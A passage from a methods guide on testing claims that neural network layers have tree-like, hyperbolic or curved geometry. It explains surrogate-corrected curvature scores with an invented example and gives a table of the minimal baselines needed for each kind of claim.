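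This limits what we can infer about curvature. Two models can agree on neighbours but differ in δ. Their Ollivier–Ricci curvatures on a graph with equal links are more likely to match.

To test curvature, the correction needs a different kind of surrogate, because shuffling the inputs breaks the match between two models but can't change either model's δ. The method still applies the same random operation at every layer and compares the best real result with the best surrogate result.

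The corrected score also has a version for δ. A perfect tree has δ = 0, so the score is (τ − δ)/τ, where τ is the value that 5% of surrogates fall below. In the invented example, τ is about 0.127 and the score is about 0.02, so the layer is only about 2% of the way from the threshold to a perfect tree, despite its p-value of 0.003.

### The baselines each claim needs

The table gives the smallest set of comparisons that can test each type of claim.

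| Claim | Least set of baselines |
|---|---|
| A layer has a tree-like or hyperbolic point cloud | Gaussian surrogates with matched covariance and lengths; one Gaussian per cluster; trees and hyperbolic samples as positive controls |
| The geometry matches a known hierarchy | reassigned labels; invented parent categories with real child categories |
| A layer's vectors lie on a curved surface | one flat Gaussian per cluster; flat patches with the same ID, scale and noise; spheres as positive controls |
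| Training produced the curvature | the same networks' initial weights, for several training runs; surrogates for each network before and after training |
| The curvature depends on learnable labels | several networks trained on shuffled labels with the same training schedule |
| Token paths are straighter than smoothness explains | surrogate paths with the same correlations between positions |
| A nearest-neighbour graph has hyperbolic geometry | graphs with the same k from a matched Gaussian and from flat points with the same ID; spherical and hyperbolic samples as positive controls |
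| Hyperbolic space fits the data better than flat space | the same two fits on data simulated from a flat model; flat models with more dimensions or an extra parameter |
| A hyperbolic network performs better because of its geometry | a flat network with an equivalent nonlinear operation and equal tuning |
| One kind of model is more curved than another | surrogates for each model; several training runs of each kind; the maximum over layers if the researcher searched for the best one |
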